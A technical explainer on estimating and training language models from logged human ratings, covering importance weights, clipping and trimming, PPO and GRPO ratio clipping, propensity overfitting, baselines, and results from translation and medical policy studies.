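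The 0.1-to-0.9 rule fails if we apply it literally to text. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, every answer of five or more tokens has a propensity below 0.1, so the rule would discard almost the whole log. The rule already causes trouble with just over ten treatments, because propensities add up to 1 and everyone must then have at least one below 0.1. *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) therefore calculates a cut-off from the data when there are several treatments. The upper limit of 0.9 is also unnecessary when we evaluate one new model, since an answer that the logging model gives very often causes no problem.

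A more sensible translation uses the chance that an answer came from the new model, given an equal mixture of answers from both models. That chance is $w/(1+w)$, so limits of 0.1 and 0.9 keep answers with weights between 1/9 and 9. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of answers kept is at most the error rate of the best classifier for telling the two models' answers apart, divided by the lower limit. With a normal log-weight and a KL divergence of 10 nats, that classifier is wrong 1.3% of the time, so the rule keeps at most 13% of the answers. The actual share is about 4%, and at 20 nats it is 0.2%.

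Dropping prompts is closer to the medical practice than dropping answers, because the model does not produce the prompts, just as a treatment does not produce the patients. A developer can set aside the prompts on which too many of the new model's fresh answers exceed a weight limit, and report the average rating on the rest. This average covers fewer prompts, but its meaning is clear as long as the developer reports which ones were dropped. Dropping individual answers removes part of the new model's behaviour, usually the part that training changed most.

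### Changing the weights

There are several ways to limit weights directly. Trimming by weight sets every weight above a limit $c$ to zero. Clipping replaces $w$ with $\min(w,c)$. Flattening raises it to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Relative weights compare the new model with a mixture of the two models instead of with the logging model alone:

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\pi}{\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_0}=\frac{w}{\alpha w+1-\alpha}.$$

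They can't exceed $1/\alpha$. Overlap weights also have a version for logged answers, $w/(1+w)$, which is half the relative weight at $\alpha=0.5$.

The table applies each method to the 1,000 answers. The true value is 0.398 throughout.

| Method | Weight, common kind | Weight, rare kind | Self-normalised estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.398 | 39 |
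| Clipped at 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.533 | 284 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 0.53 | 8.5 | 0.544 | 369 |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.563 | 595 |
| Overlap weights | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.588 | 965 |
| Trimmed above 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.600 | 990 |

The effective sample size rises in every row as the estimate gets worse, because ignoring the answers that distinguish the new model from the old one is the easiest way to even out the weights. An analyst who lowers the cap until the effective sample size looks acceptable will therefore have the most confidence in the worst estimate.

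Each self-normalised estimate is correct for a different model, one whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0$ times the modified weight. After trimming, this is the new model with its high-weight answers removed, and 0.6 is the new model's average rating on the remaining 49.5% of its output. After clipping, it is a model that gives the rare kind of answer about 17% of the time instead of 50.5%. After flattening, it is a model between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, with probabilities proportional to $\pi^\gamma\pi_0^{1-\gamma}$. As γ approaches 0, the estimate approaches the plain average of the logged ratings, here 0.596. Ackermann and colleagues used a power of 0.001 when retraining a reward model, which is very close to that extreme. Relative and overlap weights favour answers that both models give.

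Relative weights introduce no bias when the log actually comes from a mixture. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, note that developers commonly collect preferences on answers from several models. Suppose two models each wrote half of a log. The first gives some answer with probability 0.001, the second gives it with probability 0.1, and the new model gives it with probability 0.2. If the first model wrote the record, dividing by that model's propensity gives a weight of 200. Dividing by the mixture's propensity, 0.0505, gives about 4. With the mixture, only one of the two models has to cover each answer, but the developer must compute every logged answer's probability under both.

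### The bias from a cap

We can derive the bias of the clipped inverse propensity estimate for a single prompt. Its expected value is

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\min\bigl(w(y),c\bigr)\,r(y)=\sum_y\min\bigl(\pi(y),\,c\,\pi_0(y)\bigr)\,r(y).$$

Clipping thus credits the new model with at most $c$ times the logging model's probability of any answer. Subtracting the true value gives

$$\text{bias}=-\sum_y\bigl(\pi(y)-c\,\pi_0(y)\bigr)_+\,r(y),$$

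where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a cap of 10 in the example, the rare kind has a probability of 0.505 under the new model, and the cap allows it 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The excess is 0.405, and at a rating of 0.2 it contributes a bias of −0.081. The clipped estimate is therefore 0.317. A larger log with the same proportions and the same cap would have the same bias.

Clipping in effect gives the excess weight a rating of zero, so the estimate depends on the rating scale, as it did with the unlogged answer C. On a scale from −1 to 0, the same cap would give the equivalent of 0.722 on the original scale. Self-normalising gives the excess weight the average rating of everything else, which produces 0.533. In this log the self-normalised estimate is further from the truth than the clipped one, because the clipped answers are worse than the others.

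When its weights are clipped, a doubly robust estimate relies on the reward model's predictions for the part of each weight above the cap. If the reward model predicts 0.6 for every answer, the unclipped correction lowers the estimate to 0.398, but capping the weights at 10 lowers it only to 0.56. The propensities are correct in both cases, but the cap removes most of the correction they would make to a bad reward model.

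In *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for trimming. A trimmed doubly robust estimate is reliable only if the outcome model is right, so correct propensities are no longer enough. In their 10,000 simulated studies with correct propensities and a wrong outcome model, 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time without trimming, 71% with trimming at a threshold of 0.05, and 34% at 0.10.

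Their remedy is to trim, then use a polynomial in the propensity to estimate what the trimmed people would have contributed. This brought coverage back to about 95% at both thresholds while keeping the original target. In real data from a study of retirement accounts, the standard method gave an estimate that participation lowered savings by $13,042, because two people had effective weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected method gave an increase of $8,864, in line with earlier research. An equivalent correction for text would have to assume that ratings vary smoothly with the weight, but answers can have large weights for many unrelated reasons.

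No cap can make up for answers missing from the log. In the example with answers A, B and C, the logged answers have weights of 0.29 and 1.67, so a cap of 10 leaves the estimate at 0.6. Lowering the cap to 1 reduces B's weight and moves the estimate to 0.4, below even the lowest possible true value. In the bias formula, if $\pi_0(y)$ is zero, the excess is the whole of $\pi(y)$, whatever the cap.

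When C has a logging probability of e^−50, clipping removes the rare, very large values that made the estimate unbiased. The estimate's expected value becomes about 0.6, which is what nearly every log gives even without clipping. The error is the same as before, but it is now a bias that a developer can measure.

### Choosing and reporting a cap

A developer can estimate the total excess without new ratings by generating answers from the new model, computing their weights, and averaging $(1-c/w)_+$. The total excess is the share of the new model's output that the cap removes. If ratings run from 0 to 1, the true value lies between the clipped estimate and the clipped estimate plus that share, apart from sampling error. An answer that the logging model can't write, such as C, has an infinite weight and counts in full.

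For the 1,000 answers, the trade-off looks like this:

| Cap | Clipped estimate | Standard error | Share of output removed | Range for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.317 to 0.722 |
| 25 | 0.347 | 0.015 | 0.255 | 0.347 to 0.602 |
| 40 | 0.377 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.377 to 0.482 |
| None | 0.398 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.398 |

A lower cap gives a smaller standard error and a wider range. The cap of 10 looks six times as precise as no cap if we judge by standard error alone, but its bias is 15 times its standard error.

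The cap that minimises the average squared error depends on the size of the log. With 1,000 answers it is about 46, barely below the largest weight, and it reduces the typical error only from 0.031 to 0.029. With 100 answers in the same proportions it is about 26, and the error falls from 0.098 to 0.069. Clipping is therefore most useful in small logs, and the cap should rise as the log grows. For ratings between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{c/n}$, where $c$ is the cap and $n$ is the number of answers. Under overlap, the bias and the standard error therefore both shrink to zero if the cap grows, but more slowly than $n$.

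The best cap depends on the ratings of the rare answers, which an analyst can't estimate well when there are only a few of them. Fixing the cap before looking at the ratings is safer. Crump and colleagues make the same point about trimming. Their rule uses people's characteristics and treatments but not their outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to favour a particular result.

A useful report gives the raw effective sample size, the cap, the share of the new model's output that the cap removes, and the estimate at several caps. If the estimate drifts steadily as the cap rises, the clipped answers differ from the others and the bias matters. The number of clipped records is a poor substitute for the share of output removed. In the example, a cap of 10 affects only 1% of the records but removes 40% of the output.

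Assumptions about ratings can narrow the range. In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), the analyst assumes how smoothly outcomes vary with people's characteristics, then widens the interval by the largest bias truncation could cause under that assumption. In a feedback log, the equivalent assumption would be that answers with similar meanings get similar ratings.

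### PPO's clip limits updates

In language model training, "clipping" usually refers to a different operation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that takes several update steps on the same batch of answers. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the batch. Let $A$ be the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. PPO maximises the average of

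$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where ε is often 0.2. Once training has made a token in a good answer 1.2 times as likely, the objective stops rising and the token no longer affects the update. A token in a bad answer stops mattering once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum leaves movement in the wrong direction uncapped, so if a token in a bad answer has become five times as likely, training pushes it back with five times the usual force.

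PPO's objective is designed to limit how far each update goes, and its value does not estimate the new model's average reward. With whole-answer weights in place of ρ and ratings in place of $A$, the objective would be 0.299 for the 1,000 answers. Adding a constant to all the ratings would also change whether the clip's upper or lower bound applies.

Experiments show that clipping matters when a batch becomes outdated. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K with data up to 32 updates old. Two versions with clipped ratios did far better than one that ignored the data's age and one that used unclipped token weights. On one of two random seeds, the unclipped weights did worse than no weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* split each batch of answers into two, four or eight updates and found clipping essential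 for stable training in all three cases.

But a tight clip can discard most of the data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a staleness setting of 1,024, widening the permitted range to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning, so the old answers still contained useful information. Training later collapsed, which the paper attributes to updates that lower the probability of bad answers that the current model is already unlikely to produce.

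These experiments mostly use automatic rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and samples from a recent version of the same model. They are good evidence about whether training is stable, but they don't test whether clipped weights recover people's opinions from an old log.

Developers also clip the KL penalty that keeps a model near its reference copy. Tang and colleagues analyse a cap of τ on the log-weight of each sampled answer. Their bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, where β is the penalty strength, so a lower cap reduces noise. Drawing more samples does not remove the bias from clipping. With τ = 20, an answer 60 nats from the reference model gets the same penalty as one 20 nats away.

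### Token weights and whole-answer weights

PPO and GRPO give each token its own ratio, which stays moderate even when the weight of the whole answer is enormous. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the correct weight for the token at position $t$ is the product of the ratios up to and including $t$, because it must reflect how likely the new model was to reach that position as well as how likely it was to choose that token. A token ratio omits the earlier factors, so it has low variance but is biased.

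*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) puts a limit on the resulting error. Token weights correct the choice of the next token after each stored piece of text, but the stored text still comes from the old model. For answers of $T$ tokens, the gap between the true expected reward and the quantity that token weights optimise is at most

$$A_{\max}\,T^2\,\bar\kappa,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage and $\bar\kappa$ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence at each position. For a 1,000-token answer, this guarantees an error below a tenth of $A_{\max}$ only if $\bar\kappa$ is at most 10^−7 nats. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but it offers no reassurance about a log from a distant model.

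The weight of the whole answer, by contrast, also includes the ratios of all the tokens after $t$. Their product averages 1, so it adds variance without correcting anything at position $t$. Zhang and colleagues calculate the increase for independent ratios. If each token has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, then at token 100 of a 1,000-token answer, the whole-answer weight has about 12,000 times the variance of the product up to that token. At the last token the two weights are identical, so stopping the product at $t$ doesn't reduce the variance there.

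CTPO weights each token by the product of the probability ratios up to that token, clipped within limits that widen with the square root of the token's position. It had better average results than GRPO and GSPO on competition mathematics with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. However, the proof that it is unbiased assumes an advantage that depends only on the text so far. In practice, CTPO gives every token the final reward for the whole answer, and the weight does not correct for the old model having written the rest of that answer.

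GSPO raises the whole-answer weight to the power $1/T$, which flattens the weights of longer answers more. A 200-token answer with a weight of 22,000 gets a GSPO ratio of 1.05. This ratio is a convenient measure of how far the average token's probability has moved, and clipping it can stabilise training, but the ratio barely reweights the answers.

Another option is to drop the weights. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that doing so removes the variance caused by large ratios but adds a bias that grows with the distance between the models. The bias is zero only for fresh samples, so the approach suits training that replaces its data often.

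### Truncated weights for mismatched samplers

Even fresh samples can need weights to correct for differences between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software. *QaRL* (2026) separates this correction from PPO's ratio, which compares the current model's probability with its earlier version's, both computed by the training software. A second weight compares the training software's probability with the sampling software's for that earlier version. Truncated importance sampling caps the second weight.

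The mismatch can be serious. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an ordinary sampler and with one built to match the training software's probabilities exactly. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the ordinary sampler, but reached 0.534 with the matching one. In a similar run with a smaller model, the average difference per token was small, but the largest differences were close to 1 nat, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

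PPO's clip doesn't solve this problem. In GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with the matching sampler. With a mismatched one, it fell to almost zero when the training software recomputed the old probabilities, and to about 0.4 when the ratio used the sampler's own probabilities. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a mismatch can put a token's ratio outside PPO's range before any learning has happened. Depending on the sign of its advantage, that token may then contribute nothing to the gradient.

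Truncation introduces its own bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its calibrated weights keep the variance bounded but introduce a bias that depends on the truncated excess, the same kind of quantity as in the formula for a cap. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found truncated weights harmful in its experiments. It hypothesizes that this is because improbable tokens have the most variable ratios, so truncation reduces their influence most. These tokens are often how a model learns something new.

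Some developers trim instead. *P1-VL*, a model for physics problems, uses a method that masks whole answers according to their weights, so the model learns only from answers on which the two programs roughly agree. The method takes the geometric mean of the token ratios so that one limit can apply to answers of different lengths.

### Different weights for good and bad answers

An estimate of average quality has to weight good and bad answers by the same rule. Training doesn't, and Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, argue that it shouldn't. REINFORCE is the basic reinforcement learning method that raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. Their version, TOPR, multiplies each answer's update by

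$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the reward is zero or positive,}\\ \min(w,1) & \text{if the reward is negative.}\end{cases}$$

The rule for bad answers keeps the training objective bounded. Without weights, REINFORCE keeps lowering the log-probability of a logged bad answer. Because log-probability has no lower limit, the objective can improve forever while the model becomes unusable. With TOPR, a bad answer that has become a hundred times less likely has a hundredth of its original influence. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any fixed minimum weight above zero for bad answers makes the objective unbounded again.

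Good answers can get too little weight. If the current model gives a good answer a hundredth of its original probability, ordinary importance weighting also reduces the answer's influence to a hundredth, just when relearning it matters most. TOPR keeps the weight at 1. For positive rewards, this is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $1+\log w$ in the objective. Because $1+\log w$ is never larger than $w$, the result is a lower bound on the true value, and it can be far too low. For the 1,000 answers, it is 0.19, compared with 0.398.

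Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems from the starting model, gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, and trained the model on these samples without a KL penalty. Unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better than both but much worse than TOPR.

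There is weaker evidence that truncation itself is necessary. With default settings, untruncated importance weights performed as well as TOPR. Their updates grew steadily larger, but a separate limit on update size kept them under control. When Le Roux and colleagues raised that limit from 1 to 100 and used data with 60% wrong answers, TOPR still improved the model, while the untruncated weights increased the share of bad reasoning from 12% to 31%. Truncating the weights of both good and bad answers achieved slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR but did worse when correct answers were scarce.

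Other work also favours treating good and bad answers differently. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, by Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, found in theory and in experiments that training on another model's samples works better when it emphasises good answers over bad ones. *BAPO* (2025) adjusts PPO's clipping limits during training to balance the influence of good and bad answers.

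TOPR needs no propensities for good answers, so it can learn from them even when nobody recorded how likely they were. It still learns only from answers in the data. The sampler in these experiments chose from only the 500 most probable tokens at each step. If a solution needed a token outside those 500, the data contain no reward for it, and reweighting the data cannot supply one.

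## What goes wrong when a model is trained directly on logged outcomes?

A developer can train a model to maximise the inverse propensity or self-normalised estimate. With correct propensities and overlap, the inverse propensity estimate is right on average for any model fixed in advance, because overestimates in some logs balance underestimates in others. This guarantee does not apply to a model trained this way, because training searches a huge number of models for the one with the highest estimate on a single log, and so favours models whose estimates on that log happen to be too high.

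The weights make this worse than ordinary overfitting. The ratings in a log are fixed, but training can change the weights, because each one includes the new model's probability of the logged answer. The optimiser can therefore raise the estimate by changing how much each record counts, without finding a better answer to any prompt. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) named this problem propensity overfitting.

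### Four prompts with one answer each

Suppose a log contains four prompts with one answer to each. For each prompt, the logging model was equally likely to choose any of ten possible answers, so each propensity is 0.1. People rated the logged answers 3, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. A model that memorises these answers and always gives them has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 on every record. Its inverse propensity estimate is 10 × (3 + 3 + 4 + 5)/4 = 37.5, although the highest possible rating is 5.

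Subtracting 5 from every rating turns them into −2, −2, −1 and 0. A model that memorises the log now gets an estimate of −12.5. The best possible estimate is 0, and any model that never gives the first three answers gets it, whatever it writes instead. Adding the 5 back turns that 0 into a perfect score of 5.

To see how far off these estimates are, suppose the ratings depend only on how hard the prompts are, so people would rate all ten answers to a prompt the same. Every model then has a true average of 3.75, and training can't raise it.

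| Model | Weights | Mean weight | Inverse propensity | Inverse propensity, ratings shifted by −5 and back | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging model | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Memorises all four answers | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 37.5 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| Avoids all four answers | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | undefined |
| Avoids three, always gives the one rated 5 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
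| Avoids three, gives the one rated 5 in 40% of cases | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In a similar example by Swaminathan and Joachims, there are k prompts and k possible answers to each. The best possible model earns an average of 2, but a model that memorises a log without repeated prompts gets an estimate of at least k. Repeated prompts reduce the problem only slowly. If the log has n records but only l different prompts, some model still gets an estimate of at least kl/n, which is 100 when there are 1,000 possible answers and ten records per prompt. A language model has far more than 1,000 possible answers, and a single memorised answer with a propensity of e^−50 gets a weight of about 5 × 10^21.

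Clipping does not remove the incentive, since the memorising model still gets an estimate of 18.75 with a cap of 5. Penalising the variance of the estimate can make the problem worse if the zero point is wrong. Once 5 is subtracted, a model that avoids the first three answers has four terms of zero, so its estimated variance is zero and the penalty is zero.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) therefore recommends a zero point that, for ratings, is the worst possible rating. Unlogged answers then count as the worst possible answers, and for any fixed model the expected estimate is a lower bound on the true value. On the five-point scale this means subtracting 1, which leaves 2, 2, 3 and 4. Avoiding logged answers no longer raises the estimate, but memorising them still gives an estimate of 28.5 once the 1 is added back. The bound doesn't prevent this because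 it holds on average for a model chosen before seeing the log, and a model that memorises the log is chosen afterwards.

### What self-normalising repairs

The self-normalised estimate can't leave the range of the logged ratings, so 37.5 becomes 3.75, and it doesn't depend on the zero point.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested both objectives on four classification datasets with known correct labels. They trained a logging model on 5% of each dataset, sampled its predictions, and gave the learner only the number of wrong labels in each sampled prediction. On TMC, a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, the logging model got an average of 3.4 labels wrong on new items.

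With clipped inverse propensity weights and a variance penalty, the result depended on the zero point of the scores. When all scores were positive, the model had a mean weight of 2.8 on the log and got 2.2 labels wrong. When all scores were negative, its mean weight was 0.000 and it got 17.3 labels wrong. Random guessing would get about 11 wrong, so the model had learned to avoid the logged predictions, even those that were mostly correct. The self-normalised version got 2.1 labels wrong with either zero point, and its mean weight was 0.94.

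The variance penalty was still important on TMC. Without it, self-normalised training got 3.6 labels wrong, slightly worse than the logging model that produced the data. The penalty made little difference on the other three datasets.

Self-normalising provides no information about unlogged answers. In the four-prompt example, the memorising model no longer has the highest estimate, but a model that avoids the first three answers and sometimes gives the fourth gets an estimate of 5, although it is no better than any other model. Checking the mean weight doesn't reliably detect this problem. In the last row of the table, the mean weight is exactly 1, but the weights for the individual prompts are 0, 0, 0 and 4.

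The gradient of the self-normalised estimate explains why training moves in this direction. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) gives this gradient as a sum over pairs of records, where the difference between the two ratings determines how each answer's probability changes. The two records usually belong to different prompts, so the answer to a hard prompt loses probability when people rated the answer to an easy one higher.

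Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that the self-normalised objective reaches its maximum when the model gives some probability to at least one top-rated answer and none to any logged answer with a lower rating. At that maximum, an answer rated just below the top gets no probability, just like the worst answer in the log. Stopping training early can keep a model from going that far, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that nothing controls where the probability taken from lower-rated answers goes, and it may go to answers worse than the logged ones.

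If some answers lack support, a learner's incentive to favour answers outside the log can be even stronger. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) analyses a logging policy that covers only a limited range of actions. It warns that because the self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight, a learner can raise the estimate by moving its probability to the edge of that range or beyond.

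Reinforcement learning on language models has a related problem with bad examples, and Le Roux and colleagues trace the collapse of unweighted REINFORCE to it. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, large numbers of negative examples can push probability onto useless tokens until the model collapses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that, with so many possible answers, training on old data needs either balanced data with good coverage or a limit on the size of each update. Such a limit slows the model's move away from the logged answers but doesn't show which unlogged answers are good.

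### Subtracting a baseline instead

A constant baseline β offers another way to reduce the noise in an inverse propensity estimate. The analyst subtracts β from every rating, computes the weighted average and adds β back:

$$\hat V_\beta=\beta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(r_i-\beta).$$

Under overlap, this is right on average for any β chosen in advance. It is the doubly robust estimate with a reward model that predicts β for every answer. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples self-normalising is equivalent to using the new model's true average rating as the baseline. That is usually not the best choice. The baseline with the lowest variance is

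$$\beta^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\,wr)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

The earlier log of 1,000 answers shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Common answers had a weight of 0.5 and a rating of 0.6, and rare answers had a weight of 50.5 and a rating of 0.2. The best baseline is 0.196, far from the true average of 0.398. Subtracting it from every rating makes the weighted rating 0.202 for both kinds (0.5 × 0.404 and 50.5 × 0.004). Every log then gives exactly 0.196 + 0.202 = 0.398, however many rare answers it contains. Self-normalising gives a standard error of 0.032, slightly worse than the 0.031 without a baseline.

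No real log would show such a complete improvement. It happens here because there are only two kinds of answer, and all answers of the same kind have the same rating. An analyst also has to estimate β* from the log, and a log of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind. All the weights are then 0.5, and the formula divides zero by zero. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a stable default for very small samples.

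Their theorem also assumes overlap and an upper limit W on the weights. The proof bounds the chance that the mean weight falls below one half by $\exp(-n/2W^2)$. If weights can reach 22,000, which is typical at a KL divergence of 10 nats, the bound is useful only when the log has about a billion answers. For long texts, the result is a good reason to prefer a baseline once overlap is adequate, but it can't make up for poor overlap.

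The theorem is about evaluating a fixed model. In training, a baseline also determines which logged answers the optimiser avoids. With a baseline of 3.75 in the four-prompt example, the model with the highest estimate memorises the answers rated 4 and 5 and avoids the two rated 3. Its estimate is 7.5, which is still impossible. For the model in the last row of the table, the estimate is 5 whatever the baseline, because its weights average 1 and the baseline cancels out.

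Gupta and colleagues argue for using a baseline, a constant subtracted from the ratings, in training. Building on earlier work by Joachims and colleagues, they explain that maximising the self-normalised estimate is equivalent to maximising the inverse propensity estimate with a suitable baseline. The version with a baseline is more convenient because it works on small batches, while the self-normalised estimate needs the total weight of the whole log. They also derive the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient, and training with it converged substantially faster in simulated recommendation tasks. This reduces noise during training, which helps only if the model that maximises the estimate is a good one.

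### Learning to avoid the hard cases

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, studied avoidance in medical decisions. Some patients arrive much sicker than others and do worse under any treatment. A learned policy can avoid the treatments that doctors gave to the sickest patients, which gives those patients' records a weight of zero. The estimate then describes how well healthier patients did, even though the policy cannot change which patients arrive.

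In one of their examples, half the cases offer a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the others. In the other half, every action is harmful, with a reward of −1 for half the actions and −5 for the rest. The best policy earns an average reward of 0. A policy that avoids every logged action with a zero or negative reward has an estimated average reward of 1, as long as the log contains at least one success. In the harmful cases, that policy may choose an unlogged action worth −5 over a logged one worth −1.

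Holding back part of the log for validation often fails to reveal this problem, because the same kinds of cases go badly in both parts. Avoiding the usual treatments for those cases therefore raises the policy's weighted score on the validation data too. Requiring each action to have some minimum probability under the logging policy isn't enough either, because an action can meet that requirement and still be missing from the log for every similar patient, which is a practical overlap failure.

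Liu and colleagues instead restrict the policy to eligible actions, which are those the log records for the same case or for one within a set distance of it. In the four-prompt example, if no two prompts are similar, the only eligible answer to each prompt is the logged one. The model then has to memorise the log, and its self-normalised estimate is 3.75, which is correct. However, it can never learn an answer that is absent from the log.

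They tested the method on a simulator of brain tumour treatment, with values scaled so that random treatment scores 0 and the best policy trained inside the simulator scores 100. It scored 96, and its validation estimate was about 1 point too low. Two other weighted methods, one of which required a minimum logging probability, scored 77, and their estimates were about 16 points too high. This is strong evidence because the simulator provides the true value of each policy.

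Weighting did not always perform best. When Liu and colleagues changed the simulator so that the recorded features contained everything relevant to a patient's future, a cautious method based on predicting outcomes scored 100, while the eligible-actions method scored 90. The outcome-prediction method had scored only 20 in the original simulator, where the features were incomplete.

They also used hospital records of 14,971 patients with sepsis. On the test records, the estimated value was 92 with eligible actions, 90 and 87 with the two weighted alternatives, and 81 for the doctors' own decisions. Eligible actions also gave a higher effective sample size, 437 compared with 298 and 289. These figures are weaker evidence than the simulation because they come from the same kind of weighted estimate that training can exploit. But the learned policy matched the doctors' actions more often for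 the sickest patients, as it should if it avoids those patients less.

The theoretical guarantee does not carry over to text. Under it, the weights of the records near any logged case add up to at least $1-\delta L|A|$, where δ is the distance limit, L measures how quickly the policy changes between similar cases, and |A| is the number of possible actions. The sepsis data had 25 actions. If we replace 25 with the number of possible answers to a prompt, the bound is a huge negative number unless the policy hardly changes between neighbouring prompts. A practical check for language models is to compute the mean weight separately for each group of similar prompts, since an overall mean can hide groups that the model has learned to avoid.

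### Training on translation logs

Machine translation was an early test on text. Commercial systems usually show only the translation they consider most probable, so the logged translation has a propensity of 1 and every other translation has 0. Overlap fails for any new system that translates differently. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) found in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* that training on such logs can still work.

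The experiments adapted translation systems trained on general text to TED talks (German to English) and news (French to English). The systems translated about 122,000 sentences from the talks and about 30,000 from the news. Each logged translation got a simulated rating instead of one from a user. The rating was based on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

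The simplest objective multiplies each logged translation's rating by the probability the new system gives that translation, then averages the results. If all ratings are positive, this objective is highest when the system gives every logged translation a probability of 1, even the bad ones. Lawrence and colleagues therefore used the self-normalised version, then added a reward model that predicts the rating of any translation, as in the doubly robust estimate. A further version rescaled those predictions to reduce variance.

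| Training on deterministic logs | BLEU gain, TED talks | BLEU gain, news |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| With a reward model | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| With a rescaled reward model | 2.02 | 1.13 |
| Training on the reference translations | 2.82 | 2.81 |

On TED talks, most of the gain came from the reward model, which scores translations that were never logged. Random sampling during logging raised the best method's gain only from 2.02 to 2.09.

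Lawrence and colleagues suspect that the variety of source sentences made up for the lack of variety in translations. Their systems ranked translations for every sentence with the same linear formula of 12 or 14 features. One sentence's log may contain only a fluent translation and another's only a clumsy one, but together they show how fluency relates to quality. A formula with so few adjustable numbers also can't memorise tens of thousands of translations, so it could do little propensity overfitting.

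Large neural networks lack that protection. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) examines models flexible enough to fit every record. If two answers would both earn positive scores, the best policy under a weighted objective is to give whichever one the log contains, even if the other is much better. A reward model doesn't have this instability, because predicting the correct rating minimises its error whichever answer the log contains. The translation results are therefore only weak evidence about modern language models, and Lawrence and colleagues left neural networks as an open question.

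Their logs were also much better for training than for evaluation, since training can benefit from an objective that points in roughly the right direction even when its value is badly wrong. They used 10,000 randomly sampled translations to estimate the BLEU score of the system trained on reference translations. The self-normalised estimate was 4.0 points too high for TED talks and 7.8 too low for news. Adding the rescaled reward model made the estimates 6.1 points too high for TED talks and 1.0 too high for news. For comparison, the system's real advantage over the original was only 2.8 points on both datasets.

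### Preference training as causal inference

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the weighted objective to language models. It uses "direct outcome data", in which each record pairs a text with a number measuring a reader's response. The text corresponds to a medical treatment, and the aim is to learn the effect of the text itself, even if readers choose what they read.

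Their method, causal preference optimization (CPO), trains the model to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $\pi_0(y_i)$ is the probability with which text $y_i$ reached a reader. This is the inverse propensity estimate without prompts. A second version, DR-CPO, adds a model of readers' responses in the doubly robust way, which reduces the variance.

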